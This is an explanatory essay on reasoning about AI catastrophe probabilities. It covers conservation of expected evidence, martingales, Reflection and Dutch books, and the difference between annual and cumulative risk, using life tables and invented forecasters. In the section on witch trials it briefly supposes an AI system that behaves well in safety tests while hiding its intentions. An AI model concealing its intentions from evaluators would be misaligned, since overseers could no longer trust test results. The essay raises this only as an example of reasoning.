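# Expecting AI risk to rise without expecting to change your mind

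## Two statements that seem to conflict

Forecasters, researchers and company executives often give a probability, such as 5% or 20%, that artificial intelligence (AI) will end the human species or take control of the future from it. Many of them add that the danger is growing. The two statements are compatible, though to some listeners they seem to conflict. Under a standard result in probability theory, a reasonable person cannot expect, on average, to become more confident of a claim than they already are. Anyone who says AI risk will be higher in a few years therefore seems to admit that their present estimate is too low. But the result only restricts what people can expect about their own future estimates, and "the risk will be higher" is a prediction about the world in some later year.

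A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of about 0.5 in rain. To *update* is to change a credence after learning something. For example, a woman who has lost her keys may start with a credence of 0.7 that they are in her coat. After searching the pockets and finding nothing, she thinks it much more likely than before that she left them in the car.

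An *AI catastrophe* is an event in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the broader term "existential risk", which includes extinction and other ways humanity could lose its whole potential. He also reports that the question people ask him most often is how the risks have changed.

*P(doom)* is the informal name for someone's credence in an AI catastrophe. People often state it without a date or a definition. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives two typical versions of the question, one about a person's p(doom) and the other about the odds of a major AI catastrophe in the next five years. The first has no time period, and the five years in the second start whenever someone asks the question. Lohn notes that it is also unclear how much destruction counts as a catastrophe. He cites a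 study in which a group of "skeptics" gave an estimate of 0.001 and a "concerned" group gave 0.25, which is 250 times as high.

### The accusation

Prominent people often say that the danger from AI has grown or will grow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, complained that political attention had swung from AI's risks to its opportunities although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Suppose someone makes a similar claim about the future, saying in 2027 that AI risk will be higher in 2031. A critic can then argue as follows.

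1. You say that AI risk will be higher in 2031 than in 2027.
2. So you expect to hold a higher credence in AI catastrophe in 2031 than you hold now.
3. A coherent person's expected later credence in a claim equals their present credence in it.
4. So you are incoherent.

"Coherent" means that a person's credences obey the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.7 in no rain is incoherent, whether or not it rains. "Expected" has its technical sense of an average, taken over the credences a person might later hold, with each weighted by how likely the person is to hold it.

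The third premise is a real theorem, given certain assumptions about how the person learns. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it the name by which most people in the AI risk debate know it. An example that Lohn uses for another purpose shows what it amounts to. You have seen three sides of a six-sided die; one bears a star and two are blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance that the next roll shows a star is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. Now suppose that you are about to look at a fourth side. If it bears a star, the same method will give you 2/4, and if it is blank, 1/4. By your own lights the first outcome has a chance of 1/3 and the second a chance of 2/3, so the average of your possible later estimates is

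1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3,

which is where you began. You are certain to change your estimate, and you will probably lower it, yet the average stays put.

People sometimes state the premise too strongly, which makes the accusation look better than it is. *Your future self's credences should be unpredictable to you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a good reasoner to an efficient stock market, where today's prices already reflect whatever traders can foresee. It concludes that changes in one's credences should be "completely unpredictable". The die example shows otherwise, because the estimate there falls two times out of three. Commenters on the post made the same correction, noting that a person may have a credence of 0.5 now and know that it will be 0 or 1 in five minutes. They also pointed out that the rule assumes the later self is still reasoning properly. Someone about to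 enter a brainwashing machine that instils the belief that the moon is made of green cheese has no reason to adopt that belief in advance.

Lohn would object at an earlier step, to the use of a single probability. With the die, the evidence supports a star on only one side in six, but as many as four sides in six could have one, and the estimate of 1/3 hides that range. He thinks this kind of ignorance dominates in the case of AI. He may well be right, and the accusation doesn't apply to anyone who declines to give a probability for an AI catastrophe. But it is aimed at people who do give probabilities, and the averaging rule applies to them if it applies to anyone.

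So premise 3, in its correct form, can stand. The fault lies in the step from 1 to 2.

Statement 1 is most naturally read as comparing two periods. Suppose that in 2027 a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe during 2027 at 0.1%, and the chance of one during 2031, if none has happened by then, at 0.4%. The forecaster holds both credences at the same time, and they don't imply a change of mind because they are about different claims. Statement 2 compares the forecaster's opinion of a single claim at two dates. If the claim is "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051" and the forecaster's present credence in it is 8%, statement 2 amounts to predicting that in 2031 the forecaster's credence in it will, on average, be above 8%. The forecaster has not predicted this. Yudkowsky says that one cannot expect to grow more confident in "a fixed proposition", and the critic overlooks that restriction.

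A speaker might also use "AI risk will be higher" in statement 1 to mean "I will think an AI catastrophe before 2051 more likely than I do now". Statement 2 then follows trivially, because it means the same thing, and the accusation succeeds against any speaker who trusts their later judgment. The critic's argument is appealing because its first line is ambiguous. That line is a plausible report of what forecasters say only if it is about risk in different years, but it supports the second line only if it is about one opinion at different times.

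### A person of forty

Anyone who understands that the risk of death rises with age is in the same position as the AI forecaster. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Fidel Castro as an example. He had to die at some age, his chance of dying rose as he got older, and the right probability for any given year was the one in the actuarial table. We can check the accusation against the figures in such a table.

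*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) contains the official American life table. For each age, it gives the chance of dying within the year and how many of an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns would still be alive. Take a person who turns 40 in 2027 and about whom we know nothing else. Their chance of dying within the year is 0.219%. In 2031, at 44, it will be 0.266%, about a fifth higher. So in 2027 the person can truthfully say "my risk of dying will be higher in 2031 than it is now", which has the same form as statement 1.

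A 40-year-old who goes by the table should have a 73.2% credence that they will die before 90. Of the original 100,000 people, 96,428 are alive at 40 and 25,811 at 90, so 26.8% of those alive at 40 reach 90 and the rest die first. Should the 40-year-old expect to raise that credence, given that each coming year is more dangerous than the last?

They should not, because of how demographers build the table. Arias and colleagues calculate the number of survivors by applying the yearly chances of dying, one after another, to whoever is still alive. The 73.2% therefore already includes the 12.4% chance of dying between 89 and 90, along with the chances for all the other years in between. Raising the 73.2% because one's late eighties are dangerous would count the same danger twice.

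The table also shows how the credence changes as years pass without a death. The last column below is the number of survivors at 90 divided by the number at each earlier age.

| Age reached | Chance of dying within the year | Chance of dying before 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.219% | 73.2% |
| 44 | 0.266% | 73.0% |
| 50 | 0.390% | 72.5% |
| 80 | 4.6% | 56.3% |
| 89 | 12.4% | 12.4% |

Between 40 and 89, the yearly chance of dying rises more than fiftyfold. Over the same years, the chance of dying before 90 falls, because a person who has reached 80 has already survived forty of those years and has only ten left. So the two quantities can move in opposite directions. The fall is also consistent with the averaging rule. At 40, the person has a chance of just under 1% of dying before 44, in which case a friend who shared their credence would become certain that they died before 90. The average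 of that certainty and the slightly lower figure for those who reach 44, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is again 73.2%.

The figures come from a period table, which Arias and colleagues describe as a "snapshot" because it applies the death rates of 2024 to a whole life. Medicine may improve before our person turns 89 in 2076. An unexpected cure for heart disease would be a good reason to revise the 73.2% downwards, but a person who already thinks such cures likely should use a lower figure today. The table also describes the whole population, so a smoker or someone with a serious diagnosis needs different figures. In both cases the person revises because of information other than the fact that people become frailer with age, which they knew from the start.

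AI differs from ageing in ways that matter for other questions. Nobody has a table of observed death rates for civilisations with advanced AI, and an AI catastrophe, unlike death, may never come. One can also dispute whether the yearly risk from AI rises. The Astral Codex Ten essay distinguishes dangers that build up, such as a drug taken at ever larger doses, from dangers with no tendency to grow, such as the chance that a given party will abolish elections if it wins. The essay puts AI in the first group, on the grounds that AI must become powerful at some level of technical advance. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that AI will become catastrophic, but would then be disputing whether statement 1 is true. The charge of incoherence was supposed to follow from the form of the statement alone, and the person of 40 makes a statement of the same form without being incoherent.

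### What the slip costs

Governments and funders use these numbers, or at least hear them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that an estimate of 10% over a few decades, if reliable, would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society, but argues that the forecasts have no adequate foundation. That objection deserves an answer on its merits. A listener who confuses risk per year with credence in a fixed claim will dismiss the forecasts for a much worse reason. Such a listener hears an adviser say "8% before 2051, and the danger grows every year", concludes that the adviser cannot do elementary probability, and so discounts the 8%.

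The same confusion can also hide a real mistake. A second adviser might also give 8% for a catastrophe before 2051, but add, "by 2031, once we have seen the next systems, I expect to be at 20%", because the risk is growing. This sounds like the first adviser's remark, but it doesn't justify the expected increase, since the 8% should already include any foreseeable growth in yearly risk. A 40-year-old who put their chance of dying before 90 at 50%, and expected to put it at 73% ten years later "because the risk of death rises with age", would be making the same mistake. If the second adviser trusts the judgment they will have in 2031, and 20% is the average of the estimates they think they might give then, they should say 20% now.

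Critics do sometimes aim at this second target. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, an essay whose author only partly accepts the criticism, describes people whose credence in a claim, for instance that AI risk is serious, rises slowly over a long time and hardly ever falls. Others tell them to notice the trend and "just update all the way". This complaint does concern one person's credence in one claim, but a record of past increases cannot establish incoherence by itself, because each increase may have followed news that the person had no reason to expect. The critic has to show that the person expected the next increase and still left it out of their current credence. That requires asking about a claim with a date, such as "How likely is an AI catastrophe before 2051?", and then asking "What do you expect, on average, to answer in 2031?" The first adviser answers 8% to both questions,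 while the second answers 8% and then 20%.

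## What conservation of expected evidence requires and permits

Asking an adviser for today's credence, and then for the average of the credences they might hold later, is a fair test because a few lines of algebra show that the two answers must match. Let H be the claim at issue, such as "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051", and let E be something the person may be about to learn. P(H) is the person's present credence in H. P(H|E), their *conditional credence* in H given E, is how likely they think H is on the supposition that E is true, and it equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). Since E must be either true or false,

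P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E),

and the definition of conditional credence turns this into

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E).

The equation so far involves only credences that the person holds today, so a conclusion about tomorrow's credences needs a rule for learning. The usual rule is *Conditionalization*, under which a person who receives evidence E changes their credence in any claim to their old credence in that claim given E. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* calls it the most famous proposed norm for changes in credence. A person who follows this rule will have credence P(H|E) in H if they learn E, and P(H|not-E) if they learn that E is false. The right-hand side of the equation is then the average of these two possible later credences, weighted by the chance of each, and the left-hand side is their current credence.

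If we subtract P(H) from both sides, and remember that P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, the rule becomes a statement about changes:

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E).

If learning E would raise the credence, learning not-E must lower it, and the less likely result must move it further. When E is nine times as likely as not-E, the fall is nine times as large as the rise.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the witch trials as an example of reasoning that the principle rules out. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, wrote in 1631 that the courts took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches take care to seem virtuous. Such a court sets both P(H|E) and P(H|not-E) above P(H), which no coherent set of credences can do. Someone makes the same mistake if they become more worried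 about AI whenever a system misbehaves in a safety test, and also whenever one behaves well, because it may be hiding its intentions. They can coherently treat good behaviour as very weak evidence of safety, but not as further evidence of danger.

In the algebra, "not-E" can stand for the absence of any report. Suppose a laboratory would publish its test results only if it found a dangerous capability. If E is a published warning, not-E is silence rather than an all-clear. Anyone who would be worried by the warning must be slightly reassured by the silence.

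The algebra also requires H to be the same proposition throughout. If H meant "an AI catastrophe before 2051" on the left and "an AI catastrophe before 2055" on the right, the first line would be false, because the right side would also count catastrophes from 2051 through 2054.

### An 80% chance of becoming more worried

Take a person in 2023, when GPT-6 was only a name for some future model from the company OpenAI. They are 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever they mean by that. If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence in a catastrophe should therefore already be

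0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

This person's credence has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points, from 42% to 50%, and a 20% chance of falling by 32 points, to 10%. The expected change is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 32 = 0. If by "expect" they mean "think likely", they can say "I expect that I'll be more worried once I have seen GPT-6" without having any reason to be more worried today.

They have already taken account of the likely bad news, which is why their estimate of 42% is much closer to 50% than to 10%. If they moved all the way to 50% now, they would be ignoring the one-in-five chance that GPT-6 is a disappointment.

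Evidence usually arrives in more than two forms and on more than one occasion, and the rule extends to both. If a person will learn exactly one of several things, the average simply has more terms, one for each thing they might learn. For later occasions we apply the rule again from wherever the person has got to. Suppose that a scary-smart GPT-6 would lead to a year of safety research, with even odds of taking our person from 50% up to 70% or down to 30%. If GPT-6 disappoints, they stay at 10%. Seen from 2023, they have a 40% chance of ending at 70%, a 40% chance of ending at 30% and a 20% chance of ending at 10%, and the average is

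0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The average is the same after two steps because it stays the same at each one, and this holds for any number of steps. Mathematicians call a sequence like this a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is its present value. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair games. The gambler may be almost sure to win a little tonight, if they accept a small risk of losing a lot, but on average they will go home with what they brought.

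The martingale property therefore rules out an expected trend over any period, not only over the long run. A person can't coherently expect to become more worried on average over the next two years and then to calm down by the same amount, because the expected rise in the first two years would already violate the property.

### Average, direction and random walk

As with the die, a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. In the GPT-6 example, the odds are four to one in favour of a rise. Equal odds would not be enough to satisfy the rule either. Someone at 42% who saw an even chance of moving to 62% or to 40% would be incoherent, because they would expect to rise by 9 points on average.

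A coherent person's credence does not have to follow a *symmetric random walk*, in which every step is the same size and equally likely to go up or down, though some people suppose it does. A symmetric random walk is a martingale, but most martingales are very different. A credence could not follow a walk with steps of fixed size for long, because it has to stay between 0 and 1. If a person started at 42% and moved 8 points at a time, six falls in a row would take them below zero. These limits matter most near the ends of the scale. Someone at 1% can fall by only one point, so a possible rise of ten points can be at most a tenth as likely as a fall.

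The zero average is also the only restriction that the algebra places on the spread of a person's later credences in a single claim. For any list of possible later credences, with a chance for each, whose average is the present credence p, we can describe evidence that would produce it. For a later credence c that has a chance w, imagine a signal that appears with probability wc/p if H is true and w(1 − c)/(1 − p) if H is false. Conditionalizing on that signal takes the person to exactly c. In the GPT-6 example, the person must think a scary-smart model about 95% likely if a catastrophe is coming and about 69% likely if it isn't. Neither those opinions nor the unequal shifts that follow from them are odd. *Superconditioning* (2024) contains a broader result about shifts from one starting set of credences to two or more different sets of possible later ones. We can represent all of these shifts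 at once as conditionalization, within one larger space of possibilities, if and only if the starting credences are a weighted average of each set.

### Yudkowsky's random walk and Lewis's reply

Yudkowsky once wrote as though the direction of change had to be unpredictable. In a Facebook post, he described the slightly better reasoner as someone who spends their life watching others slowly make predictable updates that they made six years earlier, and whose own opinions can then be "a random epistemic walk". He also wondered whether the forecasting site Metaculus would do better if it asked users to predict its own forecast three years later. Lewis quotes the post in *Rational predictions often update predictably* and argues that it gets forecasting wrong, because good forecasters often move steadily in one direction and an observer can often guess which.

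Lewis's explanation is skew, meaning that the possible moves in one direction are small and likely while those in the other are large and unlikely. He imagines forecasting the French presidential election of 2022 several months ahead, with Emmanuel Macron a 60% favourite. The next piece of news might raise the forecast to 63% or lower it to 54%. Since the fall would be twice as large as the rise, the averaging rule requires the rise to be twice as likely. These figures would fit a forecaster who thought favourable news 70% likely if Macron was going to win and about 62% likely if he was going to lose. Even though the forecaster expects favourable news, they should still move up to 63% when it arrives, because they were not certain it would. After a few more favourable items, the forecast would have risen steadily without the forecaster making any error.

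Lewis thinks this skew is typical. Someone who learned everything would end at 0 or 100%, so a person now at 60% would have a 60% chance of ending at 100%. He argues that smaller gains in knowledge will usually be skewed in a similar way, so people should mostly expect to grow more confident of whatever they already believe. Questions with deadlines also produce skew, because the forecast tends to fall a little each day that nothing happens. He thinks forecasts resemble a symmetric random walk only in special circumstances, such as when the forecaster is close to 50% or is estimating a quantity with a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

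The tilt towards what one already believes is only a tendency, as Lewis allows when he adds "all else equal". The person at 42% thinks a catastrophe less likely than not. Complete knowledge would probably take their estimate down to zero, yet their estimate will probably rise next. This is because they will find out whether AI has become powerful before they find out whether powerful AI is safe, and the first discovery is likely to be worrying.

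Lewis is therefore right about the mathematics, and the Facebook post is wrong. The Facebook post also conflicts with Yudkowsky's own 2007 post, where he says that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low probability of strong evidence in the other. More charitably, he may have meant by "random walk" only a martingale, a sequence with no exploitable drift in its average. But then the predictable *direction* of other people's updates is no reason to criticise them.

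A steady one-way record may still be a reason for suspicion, because some forecasters are sluggish and move only part of the way when they get new evidence. If sluggish forecasters produced such a record twice as often as good ones did, and you began by thinking the two kinds equally common, a single such record should raise your confidence that the forecaster was sluggish from one-half to two-thirds, which is far from conclusive. Lewis prefers to check a forecaster's *calibration* over many questions, meaning whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A sluggish forecaster's later forecasts on each question should tend to be more underconfident than the early ones.

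Lewis also responds to the other half of Yudkowsky's remark, the satisfaction of having got there six years early. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd says 90% on each of ten questions, and nine of the ten events happen. A forecaster who says 99% every time will look far-sighted, because the crowd will move towards them on nine questions, but their forecasts are worse than the crowd's. Lewis compares the two by their Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. The crowd gets 0.180 and the bold forecaster 0.196, because the one miss raises the bold forecaster's score by more than the nine small gains lower it. People who worried about AI early and have since seen others come round to their view can't infer from this alone that they were the better forecasters.

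### How far a small credence can rise

The averaging rule limits how likely a large increase can be. Suppose a person's credence is p, and let q be the chance that at some later date it will be at least x times p. The cases in which it gets that high contribute at least q × xp to the average, and the remaining cases can't subtract anything because no credence can be negative. Since the average is p, q × xp is at most p, and q is at most 1/x.

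This limit applies to the credence on a single date. It also applies to the chance that the credence will *ever* reach x times p, even if it later falls. Suppose the person writes down their credence every day and stops for good on the first day it reaches x times p. Stopping can't shift the average of the last entry, which is still p, because a number that no longer changes has an expected change of zero. Whenever the credence reached that level, the last entry is at least x times p, so the earlier argument applies unchanged.

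For someone whose present credence in an AI catastrophe before 2051 is 1%, the limits are as follows.

| Credence | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |

A person who puts AI risk at 1% is making a mistake if they see more than a one-in-ten chance that some future system will frighten them into saying 10%. Similarly, anyone who sees an even chance of evidence that would justify 10% must already be at 5% or higher.

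These figures are upper limits, which a person reaches only if their credence would otherwise fall to zero. In the GPT-6 example, the limit on the chance of rising from 42% to 50% is 42/50, or 84%. The actual chance is 80%, because the disappointing outcome leaves the person at 10%. The less a person's credence could fall, the lower the limit on their chance of a given rise. Suppose someone at 1% thinks nothing they could learn before 2031 would take them below 0.5%. Their chance of reaching 2% by then is at most one in three, because 1% is a third of the way from 0.5% to 2%.

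The limit is strict for very small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%, a level many people would still call dismissive. The same limit applies to pessimists, who give a very small probability to there being *no* catastrophe. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster must be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never fall as low as 99%.

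Together, the two limits restrict how much a person can expect to waver. A credence of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most seven-eighths, because that requires the credence in the opposite claim to rise from 70% to 80%. A person at 20% should therefore give less than a half-percent chance to swinging up to 30% and back ten times, since (2/3 × 7/8)^10 is about 0.0046. People who report that their worry about AI rises and falls every week, and who expect this to continue, are probably responding to mood or to the last argument they read.

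None of this limits how far someone's estimate may eventually move. A person who said 1% in good faith may be at 20% a few years later. Given their 1%, they should have put the chance of this at no more than 5%, so either something surprising happened or the 1% was badly thought out. If it was badly thought out, they should correct it, because staying near 1% to be consistent would preserve the error.

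### Reflection

The derivation started from evidence and a rule for responding to it. Philosophers also discuss a principle that leads to the same average without mentioning evidence at all. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984, in a paper called "Belief and the Will", and named it *Reflection*. If P is your present credence and Pnew is the credence you will have at some later time, then for any value r that you think possible,

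P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r.

Reflection requires that, on the supposition that you will be 25% confident of H tomorrow, you are 25% confident of it now. The averaging rule follows. Your credence today is the average of your credences on each supposition about tomorrow's credence, weighted by the chance that the supposition is true, and Reflection requires each of these to equal the value supposed for tomorrow.

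Conditionalization is a rule for how a person should revise their opinions when they get new evidence. Reflection concerns how a person's opinions about the world fit with the opinions they hold, at the same moment, about their own later opinions. Van Fraassen held that each principle implies the other. In *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, Weisberg (2007) argues that neither implies the other, and that attempts to connect them depend on poor assumptions about how well people know their own minds.

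Someone can satisfy Reflection without conditionalizing. Suppose a man has resolved never to change his mind. He is 50% confident of some claim and knows that he will still be 50% confident tomorrow, whatever he hears. Conditional on being 50% confident tomorrow, he is also 50% confident of the claim now. He obeys Reflection and the averaging rule while ignoring all evidence, so passing the test of the two questions doesn't show that a forecaster learns well.

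Rescorla also gives a small formal example in which a person follows Conditionalization but violates Reflection. The person has a credence of 1/4 in one possibility and 3/4 in the other, and will become certain of whichever one is false. They can still follow Conditionalization by adopting their old credences conditional on what they now take to be true. But their present credence in the first possibility, on the supposition that they will become certain of it, is 0, and Reflection requires it to be 1. Rescorla shows that a person can't violate Reflection if they always learn the truth, including the truth about their own new credence, and conditionalize on it.

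Van Fraassen originally argued for Reflection using a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee them a loss. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 40% chance that in a month she will be 50% confident that a certain candidate will win an election. But she now gives the candidate only a 30% chance of winning on the supposition that she will have that confidence. A bookmaker can then take money from her with three bets.

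The bookmaker first pays Anna $30 for a ticket that requires her to pay him $100 if the candidate wins. The sale is void unless her credence next month is 50%. Anna finds the price fair because she now gives the candidate a 30% chance of winning if her credence becomes 50%. The bookmaker also offers her a side bet in which she gains $12 if her credence becomes 50% and loses $8 if it doesn't. This is fair too, because she thinks there is a 40% chance that her credence will become 50%. If it does, he sells her an identical ticket a month later for $50, which she then considers a fair price.

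| | Ticket she sold | Side bet | Ticket she bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence becomes 50%, candidate wins | −$70 | +$12 | +$50 | −$8 |
| Credence becomes 50%, candidate loses | +$30 | +$12 | −$50 | −$8 |
| Credence doesn't become 50% | $0 | −$8 | no bet | −$8 |

If Anna's credence reaches 50%, she has sold a ticket for $30 and bought it back for $50, so she loses $20 whoever wins. The side bet spreads that loss over all the cases, turning a 40% chance of losing $20 into a certain loss of $8. If her later credence were too low by her present standards, the bookmaker would reverse every bet.

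Rescorla objects that the loss is certain only if the bookmaker can't be wrong about what Anna thinks. The bookmaker has to know next month whether her credence is 50%, since he offers the last bet only if it is. Suppose it is 50%, but he misjudges her and doesn't offer the bet. If the candidate then loses the election, Anna keeps $30 from the ticket and $12 from the side bet, so she ends up $42 ahead. Having Anna tell him her credence wouldn't help, because people make mistakes about their own credences too. Rescorla proves that if such mistakes are possible, a person who conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability is safe from a sure loss, whether or not they satisfy Reflection. Someone who updates by any other rule is still exposed to one. Rescorla leaves open whether this is enough to justify Conditionalization, but he concludes that no argument from bets can establish Reflection.

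The objection seems right, but the damage is limited. Van Fraassen (1995) no longer relied on Dutch books when he generalised the principle and answered his critics. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) defends both Reflection and the martingale property as principles of rational learning, drawing on the value of information and expected accuracy as well as coherence over time. Rescorla notes that most philosophers still reject Reflection as a requirement on everyone, since a person may have good reason to think that their later credences will rest on misleading evidence. But forecasters who expect to learn truths and to conditionalize on them don't need the betting argument, because for them the averaging rule follows from the algebra alone.

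## Annual risk and cumulative risk

One formula connects the risk in each year to the credence in a claim such as "an AI catastrophe happens before 2051". Demographers use the same formula to build life tables like the one for the 40-year-old.

The *annual risk* in year t, written h(t), is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens in that year, given that none has happened before. Statisticians call it the hazard. A world that reaches year t without a catastrophe has a chance of 1 − h(t) of getting through it. To get through n years, the world has to get through each of them in turn, so its chance of doing so is the product

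(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

The *cumulative risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in n years, which is 1 minus the product of the annual chances of avoiding it. If the annual risk is 20% this year and 22% next year, the chance of getting through both is 0.8 × 0.78 = 62.4%, and the cumulative risk is 37.6%.

Each h(t) is conditional on the earlier years having passed safely. We can always multiply conditional probabilities in this way, so the formula holds even if the years aren't independent.

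Annual risk is easy to confuse with the chance, seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in a particular year. That chance is h(t) multiplied by the chance of reaching year t without a catastrophe. In the example, annual risk rises from 20% this year to 22% next year, but the chance seen from today falls from 20% to 0.8 × 22% = 17.6%, because the catastrophe may happen this year instead.

The life table shows the same gap on a larger scale. An 89-year-old has a 12.4% chance of dying within the year. But only about 31% of people aged 40 live to be 89, so a 40-year-old has about a 3.8% chance of dying at 89.

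Unlike annual risks, the chances seen from today add up to the cumulative risk (20% + 17.6% = 37.6%). But someone who warns that AI will be more dangerous in 2035 than in 2030 normally means the annual risk, since that is the danger people will face in 2035 if they survive until then.

### Converting between the two

If the annual risk is h every year, the cumulative risk over n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

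To go the other way, from a cumulative risk C to the constant annual risk that would produce it, the formula is

h = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe between the start of 2027 and the end of 2100. Over those 74 years, the formula gives an average risk of 0.14% a year. A 20% chance over 30 years averages 0.74% a year. These averages reproduce the total risk, but the person may not believe that any single year carries the average risk.

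Many people multiply or divide instead. Multiplying 1% by 100 years gives 100%, which would make a catastrophe within the century certain, and adding another year gives 101%. Suppose 10,000 worlds each face an annual risk of 1%. In the first year, 100 are lost. In the second year, 1% of the remaining 9,900 are lost, which is 99, and by the hundredth year the annual loss is about 37. The total is about 6,340 worlds. Multiplication overstates the total because it counts 100 losses every year, even though fewer worlds remain.

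The error is small when the cumulative risk is small. Ten years at 0.1% a year give a cumulative risk of 0.996%, which is negligibly different from 1%. The error grows quickly at higher cumulative risks, as a comparison with simple division shows.

| Cumulative risk | Years | Constant annual risk | Total divided by years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 | 0.142% | 0.135% |
| 20% | 30 | 0.74% | 0.67% |
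| 50% | 30 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 7.4% | 3.0% |

The 63% figure for a century also assumes that the annual risk would still be 1% after ninety-nine safe years. Someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is may not accept that assumption. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that the annual risk is 2% forever and that there is no risk at all. She puts this year's risk at 1% and the century's risk at 43%, which is half of the 87% that a constant 2% annual risk would produce. Each safe year would be evidence that the danger was never real, and after ninety-nine of them she would put the risk for the hundredth year at only 0.24%. The product formula still gives the right answer if she uses these falling figures instead of 1% for every year.

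Some of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, points out that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be impossible. If it is possible, it always was, so the answer isn't decided anew each year. The essay quotes Talbot Page, who wrote that in such cases "there is only one 'trial'".

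### An invented forecaster

Take a forecaster, invented for illustration, who holds the following views at the start of 2027. The figures come from no survey.

| Period | Annual risk | Chance of getting through the period, once reached | Chance, seen from 2027, that the catastrophe falls in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 2031–2040 | 1% | 90.4% | 9.5% |
| 2041–2050 | 0.2% | 98.0% | 1.8% |

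The chance of getting through all 24 years is 0.999^4 × 0.99^10 × 0.998^10, or 88.3%. The forecaster's credence in an AI catastrophe before 2051 is therefore 11.7%. Adding up the 24 annual risks would give 12.4%.

The 11.7% already includes the tenfold rise in annual risk in 2031, but a colleague who expects the danger to stay level can arrive at the same figure. An annual risk of 0.518% in each of the 24 years also gives 11.7%. So do the forecaster's annual risks in reverse order, since order doesn't affect a product. The forecaster and the colleague disagree about the cumulative risk at earlier dates. By the end of 2030 the forecaster puts it at 0.4% and the colleague at 2.1%, and by the end of 2040 the forecaster puts it at 9.9% and the colleague at 7.0%. Someone who hears only "11.7% before 2051" can't tell whether the speaker expects the annual risk to rise, fall or stay level.

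### States and transitions

Many people who think about AI risk expect it to be uneven over time, and a distinction usually credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps explain why. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a certain condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. An example is the risk that a large asteroid hits the Earth. Unless someone learns to deflect asteroids, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A *transition risk*, or step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest case.

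Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity's choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small and slowly increasing chance of dying on any given day, and these chances accumulate. Surgery carries a much larger chance of immediate death, but only once, and if it succeeds the patient can expect to live many more years.

Bostrom compares a one-off risk with a continuing one by converting both into expected years of life. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their annual risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy young adult. Under a constant annual risk, the average wait until death is 1 divided by the risk, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens the average life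 when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people would live an average of only 60 more years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, who would have the most to lose from extinction.

To state a transition risk as a series of annual risks, a forecaster has to combine it with a view about when the transition will happen. Suppose our forecaster is sure that the transition to superintelligence will happen before 2051, gives it an 11.7% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it happens, and sees no other danger from AI. The annual risks in the table then follow if the forecaster thinks there is about a 3% chance that the transition comes by 2030, an 81% chance that it comes in 2031–2040, and a 15% chance that it comes in the decade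 after. On this reading, the 1% a year describes a single danger that the forecaster can't date precisely, rather than one that recurs every year.

Delay therefore affects the two kinds of risk differently. If the whole schedule slipped by ten years, and the extra decade were risk-free, the forecaster's figure for a catastrophe before 2051 would fall from 11.7% to 9.9%. But the transition would be no safer, and the forecaster would still give 11.7% for a catastrophe before 2061. By contrast, ten fewer years of exposure to a state risk does reduce the danger.

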